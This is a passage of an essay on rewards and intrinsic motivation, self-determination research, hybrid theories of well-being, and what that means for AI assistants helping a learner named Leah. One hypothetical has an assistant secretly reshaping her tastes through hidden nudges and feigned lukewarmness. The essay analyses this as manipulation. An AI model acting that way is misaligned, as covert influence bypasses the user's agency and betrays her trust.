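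Results from very young children count somewhat against the idea that the effect depends on an inference. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2008) studied toddlers averaging 20 months old, who helped an adult nearly 90 per cent of the time when they saw him drop something or fail to reach it. The adult then either did nothing in return, thanked the child, or said "for this, you get a cube" and handed over a cube that worked a jingling toy. When the toddlers later had the chance to help again, those who had received cubes helped less than the others. A 20-month-old seems unlikely to infer that she had been helping for the sake of the cubes. She might have learned that helping got her cubes and lost interest when they stopped coming, which would not fit either explanation very well.

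The choice between the explanations matters for well-being. If the girl at the nursery has only formed a mistaken belief about herself, she may still enjoy drawing as much as ever when she does it. Kagan and Adams could then say that drawing benefits her just as much each time, and that her only loss is that she draws less often. If the certificate has made drawing feel like a job, she no longer enjoys it, and it no longer benefits her in the way they describe. We can't tell which has happened from free-choice time, because it measures what she does and not how she feels about it.

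One brain-imaging experiment gives some support to the second possibility. In 2010, Kou Murayama and colleagues had Japanese volunteers play a game that people find enjoyable, stopping a virtual stopwatch at the right moment. Half knew they would earn money for each success, while the others got a similar sum as a surprise at the end. The volunteers who had played for money chose to play less in their free time. In a later session, when nobody could earn anything, they also showed less activity than the others in brain regions that respond to reward. The game itself may have become less rewarding to them, but they may also have been disappointed that they were no longer paid to play it.

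### The dispute between the meta-analyses

By the 1990s, psychologists had run about a hundred experiments and disagreed about what they showed. Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined the results of 96 of them in 1994 and concluded that rewards do not, overall, reduce intrinsic motivation, and that praise increases it. The only rewards they found harmful were tangible ones that people expect to get merely for doing a task, and they thought the harm was slight. Two years later, Robert Eisenberger and Cameron suggested that the danger of rewards was largely a myth.

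Deci, Koestner and Ryan replied in 1999 with a meta-analysis of 128 experiments. They measured each effect by Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation. A negative figure means that people who got the reward showed less interest than people who didn't. Their main results were:

| Reward | Free-choice time | Interest people reported |
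|---|---|---|
| Praise or other positive feedback | +0.33 | +0.31 |
| Unexpected tangible reward | About 0 | About 0 |
| Expected reward for taking part | –0.40 | –0.15 |
| Expected reward for finishing | –0.36 | –0.17 |
| Expected reward for doing well | –0.28 | About 0 |

Taken together, expected tangible rewards reduced free-choice time by an average of 0.36 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rewarded person will have spent less free time on the task than a randomly chosen unrewarded person in about 60 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent if rewards had no effect. So an expected reward makes lasting indifference like the cold pianist's at most a little more likely.

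Tangible rewards had much less effect on how interesting people said a task was (right-hand column) than on how long they spent on it. Perhaps people don't notice that they have lost interest, or are too polite to say so. But the gap could also mean that rewards change what people choose to do more than what they enjoy. If so, rewards are less of a problem for a theory that requires enjoyment than the free-choice results suggest.

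The two reviews disagreed mainly because they treated dull tasks differently. Cameron and Pierce combined experiments on dull and interesting tasks. Deci and his co-authors left the dull tasks out of their main analysis, because a reward can't destroy interest that a person never had. Suppose that a reward lowers interest in a fun task by 0.4 and raises it in a dull one by the same amount. The average effect is zero, so reporting that rewards make no difference on average would be true but misleading. A teacher who wants to know how stickers will affect her pupils' interest over a whole week may reasonably want the average, but the separate figures are more useful to a hybrid theorist, who wants to know how rewards affect interest in activities that people already love.

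Researchers also disagreed about which control group to use. Suppose an experimenter pays people for beating 80 per cent of other players. The payment also tells them that they played well, which tends to increase their interest. If the control group hears nothing about how well it did, the comparison measures the effects of the money and the good news together, and these may cancel out. If the control group gets the same good news without any money, the comparison isolates the effect of the money, which usually looks worse. Both control groups are legitimate, and the first comparison is relevant to ordinary life because prizes for good work also tell people that their work was good.

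Prizes don't go to everyone, though. In a small number of the experiments, people who performed less well got a smaller reward or none, and these experiments showed the largest negative effect in the 1999 review, at –0.88. A piano competition is more like these experiments than like one in which every player wins the full prize.

Some of the disagreement came from mistakes. According to Ryan and colleagues, the 1999 review found incorrect numbers and misclassified experiments in the earlier one. Lavorata adds that Cameron and Pierce had discarded about a fifth of the effects.

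Cameron and her co-authors seriously challenged the new results in *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation* (2001), which Ryan and colleagues overlook when they say that nobody did. Cameron's team reanalysed the experiments, this time separating dull tasks from interesting ones. They found that rewards for dull tasks *increased* the time people later chose to spend on them. For interesting tasks, they accepted that tangible rewards do harm when they are expected and only loosely tied to performance, but they still denied that rewards for doing well are harmful.

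The two sides were now quite close on the facts but disagreed about what teachers should do. Cameron's side held that harmful effects are limited and easy to prevent. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, rejected the view that undermining is largely irrelevant to education. Deci and colleagues seem to have the better case, because most of the stickers and sweets that adults hand out are tangible rewards that a child knows about in advance and gets for doing or finishing something, even though such rewards are a narrow category in the experiments. The 1999 review also found that tangible rewards tended to harm children's interest more than college students', and that praise helped children less.

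A later meta-analysis of free-choice experiments found very similar figures: –0.41 for expected rewards, –0.48 for rewards for finishing a task and –0.24 for rewards for doing it well, with no significant effect for unexpected rewards. This agreement suggests that the calculations are sound, but it is less reassuring about the experiments themselves. Many were small, and if journals favoured striking results, a meta-analysis of published work will overstate the effect. The true effect of an expected reward may well be closer to zero than –0.4. Publication bias probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because journals that favoured evidence against rewards would have had no reason to publish so many experiments in which praise increased interest.

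### Pay and how well people perform

Christopher Cerasoli, Jessica Nicklin and Michael Ford (2014) examined how intrinsic motivation and incentives relate to performance in a meta-analysis of 183 samples from schools, workplaces and sport, with more than 212,000 people. Intrinsic motivation correlated with performance at between 0.21 and 0.45, and it still predicted performance when people were also getting incentives. When the two were analyzed together, intrinsic motivation was the better predictor of the quality of performance, and incentives were the better predictor of quantity.

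Incentives and interest can therefore motivate a person at the same time, as when a musician loves her work and also wants her fee. But Cerasoli and his co-authors found that intrinsic motivation mattered less to performance when an incentive was tied directly to that performance. This doesn't show that the incentive reduced anyone's interest. A salesman who gets a bonus for every sale has a reason to sell whether or not he likes selling, so how much he likes it makes less difference to his results. Most of these figures are also correlations, which may arise partly because people come to enjoy what they are good at.

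Performance is the wrong measure for a hybrid theory, because a person can perform well without enjoying the activity. The cold pianist plays as well as anyone. If a fee kept her playing superbly but destroyed her pleasure in music, her audiences would notice no change, but on a joint-necessity view her playing would no longer benefit her.

### What eight minutes alone can show

A free-choice period has an important advantage over a questionnaire because a student who wants to please the experimenter can easily say the puzzles were fascinating, but is less likely to keep doing them when he thinks nobody is looking.

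A student's behaviour can still suggest more or less interest than he has. In Deci's 1971 design the break came in the middle of the session, so a student might have carried on with the puzzles because he expected more of them and wanted to do well. People who see a task as a test of their ability sometimes keep at it to prove themselves, without enjoying it. A student who worked hard for his dollars might put the puzzle down because he is tired of it for the moment, much as someone who loves cooking may not want to cook the evening after a large dinner party.

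Indranil Goswami and Oleg Urminsky tested something like this last possibility in *The Dynamic Effect of Incentives on Postreward Task Engagement* (2017). They had people choose repeatedly between a work task and something more relaxing, paid them for the work for a while, and kept recording their choices after the pay stopped. People did less work immediately afterwards, as Deci would have predicted, but they soon went back to working as much as before, or more. An experiment that ended a few minutes after the pay stopped would have recorded only the drop. Goswami and Urminsky concluded that people were taking a break and had not lost their intrinsic motivation.

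This doesn't explain why the nursery children were still drawing less after a week or more, when they had had plenty of time to rest. Also, people who choose between work and relaxation may not have liked the work much to begin with, so we can learn less from their recovery about someone who is paid to do what she loves.

Outside the laboratory, Gary Charness and Uri Gneezy (2009) paid students to go to a gym for a month and found that they went more often even after the payments ended. The whole increase came from students who hadn't gone regularly before. As with dull tasks, these students had no habit or enthusiasm for the payment to damage, and it gave them a chance to acquire one. But their attendance doesn't show that they came to enjoy the gym. Some may have kept exercising for what it brought them, as the cold pianist keeps playing.

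Simon's father therefore risked little by offering sweets, at least at the beginning, because Simon had no interest in the piano for a reward to weaken. Without the sweets, he might never have played long enough to find that he liked it. Sweets would have been a worse idea for a boy who already played every day by choice. That boy would probably have done better with honest comments on how well he was playing, or an occasional treat he hadn't been promised. The experiments followed children for only a week or two after a single reward, so they don't show how ten years of sweets, prizes and fees would affect a person's love of music.

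## Whether acting from one's own motives goes with flourishing

Deci's experiments on rewards led him and Richard Ryan to ask what people need in order to be motivated, and whether people who act for their own reasons are better off. In *Self-Determination Theory and the Facilitation of Intrinsic Motivation, Social Development, and Well-Being* (2000), they proposed three innate psychological needs. Autonomy is the sense of doing something willingly, competence the sense of being able to do it well, and relatedness the sense of belonging with other people.

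A person can be autonomous in this sense without being independent. A son who takes over the family bakery because his parents asked him to can be fully autonomous, provided he is glad to do it.

### How a reason becomes a person's own

Rosa is fourteen and does her chemistry homework because her father takes away her phone if she doesn't. By winter he has stopped checking, but she carries on because she feels ashamed when she skips it. Then she decides she wants to be a vet, learns that vets need chemistry, and starts to think the homework is worth doing. One evening she finishes it and keeps reading for another hour because she wants to know why some metals rust and others don't.

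In self-determination theory, Rosa's motivation starts as *external* regulation, through reward and punishment. It becomes *introjected* when she puts the pressure on herself through guilt and pride. It is *identified* when she works because she thinks the work is important, and *integrated* when that also fits with everything else she values. Reading for its own sake is *intrinsic* motivation. Internalisation is the process of moving from her father's reason to her own.

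The last step, to intrinsic motivation, differs from the others because it requires Rosa to become interested in the chemistry itself. Her wish to be a vet could become fully her own, and balancing equations might still bore her.

The theory therefore separates two attitudes that philosophers also separate. Personal importance resembles the endorsement that Dworkin requires, and interest resembles the enjoyment that Adams and Kagan require. The match isn't exact, because a person can think something important merely as a means. If Rosa values her chemistry homework only because it will get her into veterinary school, she endorses being a vet, and a hybrid theorist has no reason to say that the homework is good for her in itself.

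The two attitudes also tend to occur together. In 2017, Joshua Howard and his colleagues tested the order of the motives with data from 486 samples and more than 200,000 people. As the theory predicts, neighbouring motives were usually the most closely related, but the researchers couldn't distinguish integrated from identified motivation, so the theory may have one stage too many. At work, personal importance correlated at 0.76 with interest, at 0.66 with guilt and pride, and at only 0.19 with external pressure. People like the surgeon who believes in her work but has stopped enjoying it seem to be a minority, which makes it hard to tell from surveys which attitude matters more.

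### Students and their reasons

*Student Motivation and Associated Outcomes* (Howard et al., 2021) combined 344 samples totaling 223,209 students. The table gives some of its correlations, as listed in *Summary of Meta-Analyses Included*, a supplement to a later review. For comparison, the average effect in psychology is about 0.21.

| | External pressure | Guilt and pride | Personal importance | Interest |
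|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | –0.10 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Vitality | –0.18 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| General satisfaction | 0.00 | –0.01 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Anxiety | 0.12 | 0.13 | –0.12 | –0.15 |
| Intention to continue | –0.02 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Objective performance | –0.03 | –0.01 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

Students who work out of interest or because they think the work important tend to feel better than students who don't. The figure of 0.69 for interest and enjoyment is weak evidence of this, since the two overlap by definition. The figures for personal importance are more informative, because a student can think her work important without liking it. This motive goes with satisfaction almost as strongly as interest does, which mildly supports Raz and Dworkin, who don't think a person must enjoy an activity to benefit from it. But since most students who value their work also like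 it, the correlation may come largely from those who do both.

Students motivated by guilt or pride report a little more enjoyment and a little more anxiety. This is relevant to the psychologist Robert Vallerand's distinction between *harmonious* and *obsessive* passion. Two chess players may both love the game, think it important and give it most of their free time. One has a harmonious passion, which she has taken up freely and which leaves room for the rest of her life. The other has an obsessive passion. He feels that he has to play, perhaps because his self-respect depends on winning, and he can't easily stop. On Kagan's theory, chess benefits both of them as long as they enjoy it. Raz could say that the second player is less than wholehearted, or that his goal is really to avoid feeling worthless. Koethe's uncertainty about whether Darger's story was an artistic commitment or a compulsion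 is partly uncertainty about which kind of passion Darger had.

### Goals that fit the person

Sheldon and Elliot studied people's goals over time in *Goal striving, need satisfaction, and longitudinal well-being* (1999). They argued that people put more sustained effort into goals that fit their interests and core values, so they are more likely to achieve them, and that they gain more well-being when they do. Their model fitted three sets of data. The World Database of Happiness entry *Sheldon & Elliot (1999)* describes one sample of 169 American students who filled in questionnaires over three months, and lists another of 73.

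The second claim is an interaction of the kind that hybrid theorists look for, because how much success adds to well-being depends on the person's attitude to the goal. With made-up numbers, achieving a goal might add 1 point to a student's well-being if she took it on to please her parents, and 3 points if it was her own. But the goal doesn't have to be worthwhile. A man who had always wanted to knock down a great many icicles, and did so, would get all 3 points. The result therefore fits Raibley's theory, on which people benefit by realising their own values, better than it fits a theory that also requires those values to be sound.

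### How far to trust the questionnaires

In most of these studies the same person reports both her motives and how she feels, so someone in a good mood may answer both sets of questions cheerfully. Researchers have measured some outcomes in more than one way, which gives us an idea of how much this matters. Students' interest correlates at 0.32 with their own reports of how well they do, but at only 0.13 with objective performance. Among salespeople, intrinsic motivation correlates at 0.44 with their own ratings of their performance, at 0.12 with their managers' ratings and at 0.19 with objective measures. We can't check a student's vitality against her school records, so we don't know how much to deduct from the correlation for vitality.

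The direction of causation is also uncertain. Rosa may feel better because she has become interested in chemistry, or she may have become interested because she made friends that year and stopped feeling tired.

*We Know This Much is (Meta-Analytically) True* (Ryan, Duineveld and colleagues, 2022) reviews 60 meta-analyses and reports little sign that the link between acting from one's own motives and flourishing holds only in countries that prize personal choice. In one of them, Gavin Slemp and colleagues combined 72 studies of managers from nine countries. Employees whose managers supported their autonomy had more interest in their work (0.34) and greater well-being, and the size of these links didn't depend on the country. This is evidence against a large cultural difference, though nine countries are too few to rule out a modest one. Another reason for caution is that Ryan is one of the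 theory's founders and his team didn't register the review in advance.

Some results don't fit the idea that acting from one's own motives goes with flourishing. *Paths to Autonomous Motivation and Well-being* found that, among students in the health professions, autonomous motivation had no detectable link with well-being (0.05) once the model included the needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness. Competence (0.29) and relatedness (0.32) were both linked to well-being. Perhaps the study couldn't separate autonomous motivation from the need for autonomy, since the path between them was 0.82. But it is also possible that friends and a sense of doing well matter more to these students' well-being than why they are studying.

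### Trials of autonomy support

Experiments give better evidence about cause. A doctor who supports a patient's autonomy explains the reasons for her advice, offers choices and acknowledges that change is hard, instead of giving orders or warnings. Paschal Sheeran and his colleagues combined 65 tests from randomised controlled trials in which some people got this kind of support with their health. The average effect on behaviour was 0.11, which means that if we picked one person who got the support and one who didn't at random, the first would have done better about 56 per cent of the time. The effect was 0.12 for physical activity and 0.08 for giving up smoking. In a meta-analysis of 73 experimental studies, Nikos Ntoumanis and others found small improvements in psychological health by the end of the programmes.

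So supporting people's autonomy seems to do them some good, but not much. It is less clear that their own motivation is responsible, since a doctor who explains and listens is also kinder and easier to understand than one who doesn't. Fiona Gillison and her colleagues examined 74 studies of programmes that support autonomy, most of them randomised. People noticed the support (an effect size of 0.39), but their autonomous motivation rose only about half as much (0.20), and no single technique had much effect independently of the others.

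Simpler experiments test one technique at a time. In 23 of them, giving people a reason for a task made them value it more (0.16) and feel more autonomous (0.20), although they also felt slightly less competent. Erika Patall and her colleagues found, across 41 studies, that giving people a choice increased their intrinsic motivation (0.15). The most effective choices were unrelated to the substance of the task, such as what colour of pen to use or what music to exercise to. If choosing a pen makes a pupil enjoy writing an essay more, it has changed her attitude without changing the worth of the activity.

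### What people want, and not only why

Self-determination theorists compare goals by their content. Tim Kasser and Ryan distinguished *intrinsic* aspirations, such as close relationships and personal growth, from *extrinsic* ones, such as wealth and fame. In 1996 they reported that people who gave relatively more importance to intrinsic aspirations had more vitality and less depression and anxiety. Later studies found similar patterns in Germany, Hungary, China, Singapore and South Korea.

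Emma Bradshaw and her colleagues brought the evidence together in 2022 and found that intrinsic aspirations correlated with well-being at 0.24. The result for extrinsic aspirations, such as wealth and fame, depended on how researchers scored them. How much people wanted these things was hardly related to their well-being (0.07), but how much they wanted them *compared with their other goals* was negatively related to it (–0.22). The second figure comes from only 2,216 people, against almost 42,000 for the first. Wanting to be rich seems to do little harm unless it leads people to care less about having friends.

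Although friendship is more worthwhile than fame, this is not clear evidence for the hybrid theorist's view that worth matters, because there are two other possible explanations. First, people may pursue money under more pressure than they pursue friendship, so the difference could come from their motives. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare people who had chosen their goals equally freely. Second, even if the content of a goal makes a difference by itself, Kasser and Ryan can explain this without appealing to worth, since they hold that friendships satisfy basic needs and fame mostly doesn't. On their account, counting grass is bad for a person because it leaves them lonely and unchallenged, much as Arpaly said about the goldfish. Kasser and Ryan would therefore have no objection if the counter joined a friendly club of skilled counters.

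The most useful comparison for a hybrid theorist would hold either the worth of an activity or the person's engagement with it fixed and vary the other, as psychologists have done in studying motives. Ryan and colleagues cite research by Netta Weinstein and Ryan which found that people who help others out of guilt don't get the same benefits as people who help willingly. Both groups do something worthwhile, so the difference seems to come from their engagement.

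Suppose instead that two groups of volunteers spend a year copying out old weather records, all equally willing and absorbed. One group's transcripts go to climate scientists. The other group's are thrown away, and the volunteers never find out. Questionnaires about how they feel would presumably show no difference between the groups. A hedonist would conclude that both had benefited equally. Wolf would answer that the second group's lives were less meaningful than they thought, and that the questionnaires could not have detected this. The experiment would not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what to measure.

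### A nutrient or an ingredient

Similarly, the evidence on motives doesn't show that engagement is *part* of what benefits a person. Vitamin C keeps people healthy, but it isn't part of what being healthy is. If another substance prevented scurvy equally well, we could be just as healthy without the vitamin. Ryan and colleagues call the satisfaction of the three needs "essential nutriments", and nutrients are causes of health. A hedonist can accept every correlation and trial, and say that acting from one's own motives is good for people because it makes them feel better. Raz would say that wholehearted pursuit is itself a large part of living well, but he and the hedonist would expect the same data.

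Psychologists' choices of measure show how little the data can settle. Sheldon and Elliot treat satisfying the needs as a step between achieving a goal and well-being. *Self-concordance theory and the goal-striving reasons framework* (Ehrlich, Cripps and Ehrlich, 2026) counts need satisfaction among the indicators of *eudaimonic* well-being, which is flourishing as opposed to feeling good. Whether need satisfaction is a cause of well-being or part of it was decided in these studies by how the researchers classified it, not by an experiment.

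Defenders of the theory can reply that an essential nutrient is more than an ordinary cause. If nobody flourishes without some autonomy, parents and teachers should protect it whether it is a part of flourishing or only a condition for it. This is a good answer for most practical purposes, but it requires the needs to be essential, which Anja Van den Broeck and her colleagues questioned in 2016. In 99 studies of people at work, satisfied needs predicted good outcomes better than unsatisfied needs predicted bad ones, whereas lacking an essential nutrient should make people ill. Ryan's team answers that an unmet need differs from a frustrated one, and that frustration predicts the bad outcomes. A clerk has an unmet need if his job gives him little freedom, and a frustrated one if his manager humiliates him.

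Some philosophers could go further and treat the needs as facts about human nature. Kraut, for example, thinks that people flourish by exercising their powers and enjoying it. If people in every culture do badly when they act only under pressure, he could take this as a sign of how human powers properly work. But he would rely on his theory that flourishing consists in the healthy exercise of such powers, and the surveys don't support that theory over hedonism.

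Whether engagement causes a benefit or is part of it matters most when something else could produce the same effect. Suppose a drug gave the cold pianist all the vitality, satisfaction and calm that go with loving one's work, while she went on playing only for the fee. If her lack of engagement was bad for her only because of how it made her feel, the drug solves the problem. But if engagement is part of the benefit, her playing still does her no good, even though she feels much better.

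## Whether an AI can benefit people only through their own motivation

If engagement is part of what makes an activity good for someone, then nobody can make the pianist's playing good for her without changing how she feels about it. Her parents couldn't, and an AI system couldn't either. It is tempting to conclude that an AI can benefit people only through their own motivation. But that conclusion runs together three claims:

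- An activity benefits a person in itself only if she is engaged in it.
- A helper may not produce engagement by bypassing a person's judgement.
- A helper must serve only the motives that a person already has.

On a joint-necessity view, the pianist must be engaged in order to benefit. The view has no implications for how she must come to be engaged or what other people may do to her, so someone could hold it and still think it all right to hypnotise her into loving Schubert.

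To rule out hypnosis, a theorist has to add something, such as a condition on how engagement arises, like Sumner's requirement of autonomy, or the moral premise that it is wrong to bypass people's judgement, even for their own good. The choice matters if we are designing a helper to do people as much good as possible. Under the autonomy condition, love induced by hypnosis brings no benefit, so the helper has no reason to induce it. If such love is very beneficial but wrong to produce, the helper does have a reason to use hypnosis, and something other than the aim of doing good has to stop it.

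The claim that a helper must serve only a person's existing motives conflicts with what good teachers do. MacIntyre's seven-year-old wants candy and has no desire to learn chess. A helper limited to the child's present motives should give him the candy and not teach him chess, whereas a good teacher hopes to give him a motive he doesn't yet have. None of the theories in dispute requires this limit, since even a desire theorist can count the desires the child will have later.

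A looser reading of the claim allows some teaching. Callard's student already wants to love classical music, so a teacher who helps her come to love it serves a motive she has. This reading covers adults who ask to be taught, but it still leaves out the child.

### Four ways to help with Italian

Leah has a box of letters her grandmother wrote from Naples, and she has twice started learning Italian to read them. She likes the sound of the language and thinks learning it would be good, but both times she gave up within weeks, and on most evenings she would rather watch television. She tells an AI assistant all this and asks for help with the first letter.

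The assistant could translate the letter. Leah would then know within a minute what her grandmother wrote, and she would be moved. Reading the letter in English is worthwhile and she cares about it, so every view counts it as a benefit. She would miss only whatever good there is in learning Italian.

The assistant could tutor her instead. They read a few lines a night, she guesses what words mean before it explains them, and she starts to notice when her grandmother is joking.

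The AI could also count the days on which Leah practises and congratulate her on an unbroken run. She then does five minutes of easy exercises before midnight to keep the number from going back to zero. She learns some vocabulary, but she enjoys the number rather than the language, just as the reader who eats chocolate while holding a book of poems enjoys the chocolate rather than the poems.

Or the assistant could try to change her tastes without telling her. It slips Italian songs into her playlists, mentions Naples in conversations about other things, and sounds slightly less enthusiastic whenever she mentions her other hobbies. After a year she loves Italian for what is good about it.

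With made-up numbers for how much she enjoys the Italian and how much her learning is worth, three of the rules for combining the two give these results:

| | Enjoyment | Worth | Joint necessity (product) | Additive | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tutoring | 4 | 6 | 24 | 10 | 22 |
| Daily streak | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Shaping her tastes | 7 | 6 | 42 | 13 | 34 |

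The scores cover only the good of learning Italian, and we should compare them only down a column. On the additive and mixed views, Leah would also gain a little from her pleasure in the streak.

The views differ most clearly on the streak. On the joint-necessity view, keeping it up for five hundred days does Leah no good in itself. On the additive view, the Italian she picks up is a small benefit even if she doesn't care about it. A mixed theorist agrees, but thinks she would gain much more if she came to like the language. Both hybrid views therefore give the assistant a reason to treat the streak as Simon's father might have treated the sweets, and to drop it once she would practise anyway.

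The bottom row is awkward for hybrid theorists. When shaping her tastes raises her enjoyment from 4 to 7, the additive score goes up by less than a third, the mixed score by just over half, and the product by three-quarters. So a helper that accepted only a hybrid theory would have a stronger reason to shape people's tastes than a pluralist helper would, at least when the activity is very worthwhile. If a benefit depends so heavily on what we care about, a benefactor has more reason to change what we care about. This undercuts some people's hope that hybrid theories will protect us from benefactors who ignore what we care about.

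This holds only if Leah really comes to appreciate Italian. If the assistant gave her a delight like the one from Dev's pill, unrelated to what she is reading, the product would still be zero.

It also matters that she didn't know. Suppose Leah had asked the assistant to help her acquire the taste, and it had played her the same songs. The result might be identical, but she could have told it to stop if she got tired of Naples, and she would have had a say in how she was changing. A hybrid theory by itself can't explain why this is better, since her enjoyment and the worth of what she enjoys are the same in both cases. It needs one of the two additions that rule out hypnosis.

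### Benefits that need no enthusiasm

An AI system that finds a tumour early benefits a patient who has no interest in scans. A strict joint-necessity theorist can agree, because the theory concerns what is good in itself, and the scan is good for what it makes possible. If the patient loves gardening, the system has given her more years in which to garden. A pluralist might add that health is a separate good. If the treatment also ends her pain, that benefits her on any view on which misery can be bad for a person without her engagement. So an AI can benefit people without working through their own motivation. A joint-necessity theorist can claim at most that an AI can't supply the *engaged* part of a good life by bypassing the person's attitudes.

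The translation also saves Leah the hundreds of hours it takes to learn Italian. If she loves singing in a choir, spending her evenings there may be better for her than studying a language she only half wants to learn. Hybrid theories don't imply that a helper should get people to care about as many worthwhile things as possible. The pianist's accountant may help her a great deal by doing her tax return, even though doing it herself would take some skill.

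A helper may also be wrong about what is worthwhile. An AI assistant might rate learning Italian above watching television only because the people who wrote its training data did. A teacher with odd tastes affects a few dozen pupils, but an assistant with odd tastes could push millions of people in the same direction, leaving fewer people with different tastes to correct it.

The AI could just as easily misjudge engagement. If it judged how much Leah cared about Italian by how often she practised, it would count her streak as a great success even if she cared little about the language.

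These are good reasons for a helper to follow people's own choices most of the time, and hedonists and objective list theorists can accept them too. People may also have a right to run their own lives whether or not they run them well, which is why Dworkin would let the Jehovah's Witness have his transfusion. A designer can therefore tell an assistant to respect Leah's decision without a theory of what is good for her.

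### What developers say they want

Two AI companies have published detailed accounts of how they want their models to treat users. Both companies face Leah's problem, though neither takes a position on hybrid theories of well-being.

In *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its model Claude to give appropriate weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests, while avoiding paternalism. The document treats reliance on Claude as good or bad depending on whether the user would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, and then there is nothing wrong with just providing it. It is different if she has said that she wants to improve her own abilities, as Leah partly has.

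This resembles Dworkin's endorsement constraint, but Dworkin asks whether a person endorses a component of her life, such as reading Italian, whereas Anthropic asks whether she would endorse *relying on Claude* for something. Leah might be content to rely on Claude for translation, but we couldn't infer from that whether learning Italian would be good for her.

Anthropic's remarks on engagement apply more directly to the streak. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only as a trusted friend is, someone we return to because they add to our lives and not out of compulsion. If Leah opens the app at five to midnight because she can't bear to lose her streak, her motive is closer to compulsion.

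The secret campaign to change her tastes also seems to be ruled out. Anthropic defines manipulation as influencing someone's beliefs or actions "through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency", and says that Claude should never do it. The definition includes beliefs and actions but not enjoyment, which is what Kagan and Adams care about. A helper could, in principle, change what Leah likes without giving her a false belief or pushing her into any particular action. But the campaign would probably still count as manipulation, because it works by hiding what the assistant is doing, and Anthropic also forbids hidden agendas. Openly playing her a song and asking what she thinks of it would be fine.

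Anthropic's reasons for this rule are that manipulation would be unethical and would undermine people's trust in Claude, and that a system that talks to so many people could damage how a whole society reasons. These are moral reasons, and they don't depend on a theory of what benefits people or which enjoyments count. Anthropic also wants Claude to support people's growth without imposing its own notion of what is good for different individuals. These two aims can conflict, because someone who is happy as he is may not want to grow. Anthropic never says whether growth benefits a person who doesn't care about it, so both pluralists and hybrid theorists could agree with all of this.

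OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. The models should instead follow a ranked set of instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI chose this approach because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. If it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions for everyone. This approach respects people's choices without relying on a theory of well-being.

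OpenAI has also committed to optimising responses for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Applying that phrase requires deciding which time is beneficial. Leah's five minutes before midnight do her no good in themselves on a joint-necessity view and a little good on an additive one, and the commitment doesn't include a way to choose between these views.

At the end of October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, which *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces. One is faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI describes as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them" (quoted in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). On its own, this sounds a lot like serving only the motives people already have. But another of the values is facilitating human agency,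 which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A tutor does this, and may leave a pupil wanting things she didn't want before.

An AI can be faithful to someone's intent without taking every request literally. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes the Spec's example of a person who wants help comparing job offers. The model may use priorities she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it states the assumption and lets her correct it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the model should also check with people when it expects they might not endorse a request on reflection, or when there is a new opportunity they might want.

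In Leah's case, the two companies' guidance implies much the same response. The assistant should translate the letter she asked about, and it could mention that she once wanted to learn Italian and ask if she'd like to try the next letter herself. That seems right whether learning Italian would be worth 24 to her or 10.

A model can act like a good teacher for reasons unrelated to the pupil's good. In an older example, from OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), a developer has told the model to act as a maths tutor and give hints instead of solutions. The example is about whose instructions have priority. The student may well be better off working out the answer, but the model withholds it because the developer told it to.

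Both companies describe what they are aiming for. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match its constitution. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's statement that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec.

### Measuring flourishing

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) presents a benchmark, produced under the direction of a company called Gloo, for testing whether AI models support people's flourishing. The paper borrows a definition of flourishing as "a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good", and treats flourishing as having several dimensions.

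This definition leaves open whether happiness and achievement must be connected, as Sarch's example of Jack and Jill shows. Jack and Jill both do well in happiness and achievement when these are assessed separately, but only Jill enjoys her worthwhile projects. A benchmark based on Adams's or Kagan's view would have to test whether a model helps people connect happiness and achievement, for example by noticing that someone is proud of her research but has stopped enjoying it.

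A benchmark also needs a standard of worth, and people disagree about which one to use. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) openly adopts a Christian standard, which has the merit of being clear to readers. But a model that did well by that standard might encourage prayer in someone like Dworkin's atheist, who would reject the standard.

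### When effort is no longer needed

Suppose Leah gets an earpiece that translates perfectly as people speak, so she can now talk to her cousins in Naples all evening. She is the one having the conversation, and she may love it, but understanding the Italian is not her achievement.

In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021), John Danaher and Sven Nyholm discuss losses of this kind in the workplace. They argue that achievement is a key part of what makes work meaningful, and that automation can leave an "achievement gap" because a good result isn't much of an achievement for someone who contributed little to it. There may be nobody who deserves credit when a machine does something excellent, which they compare with the better-known worry that there may be nobody we can fairly blame when a machine causes harm.

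Their argument doesn't rely on a hybrid theory, but a hybrid theorist would give a different account of who loses something. A radiologist, for example, may have spent years learning to read difficult scans and now mostly approve the readings of a machine that is better at it. She may still go home pleased that the patients are doing well. On a joint-necessity view, her work has still become less good for her, because less of what she is proud of is her own doing. Her colleague never cared about reading scans and worked only for the salary. On the same view, he loses nothing to automation except perhaps his salary, because using his skill didn't in itself benefit him. A pluralist who values achievement thinks both of them lose something.

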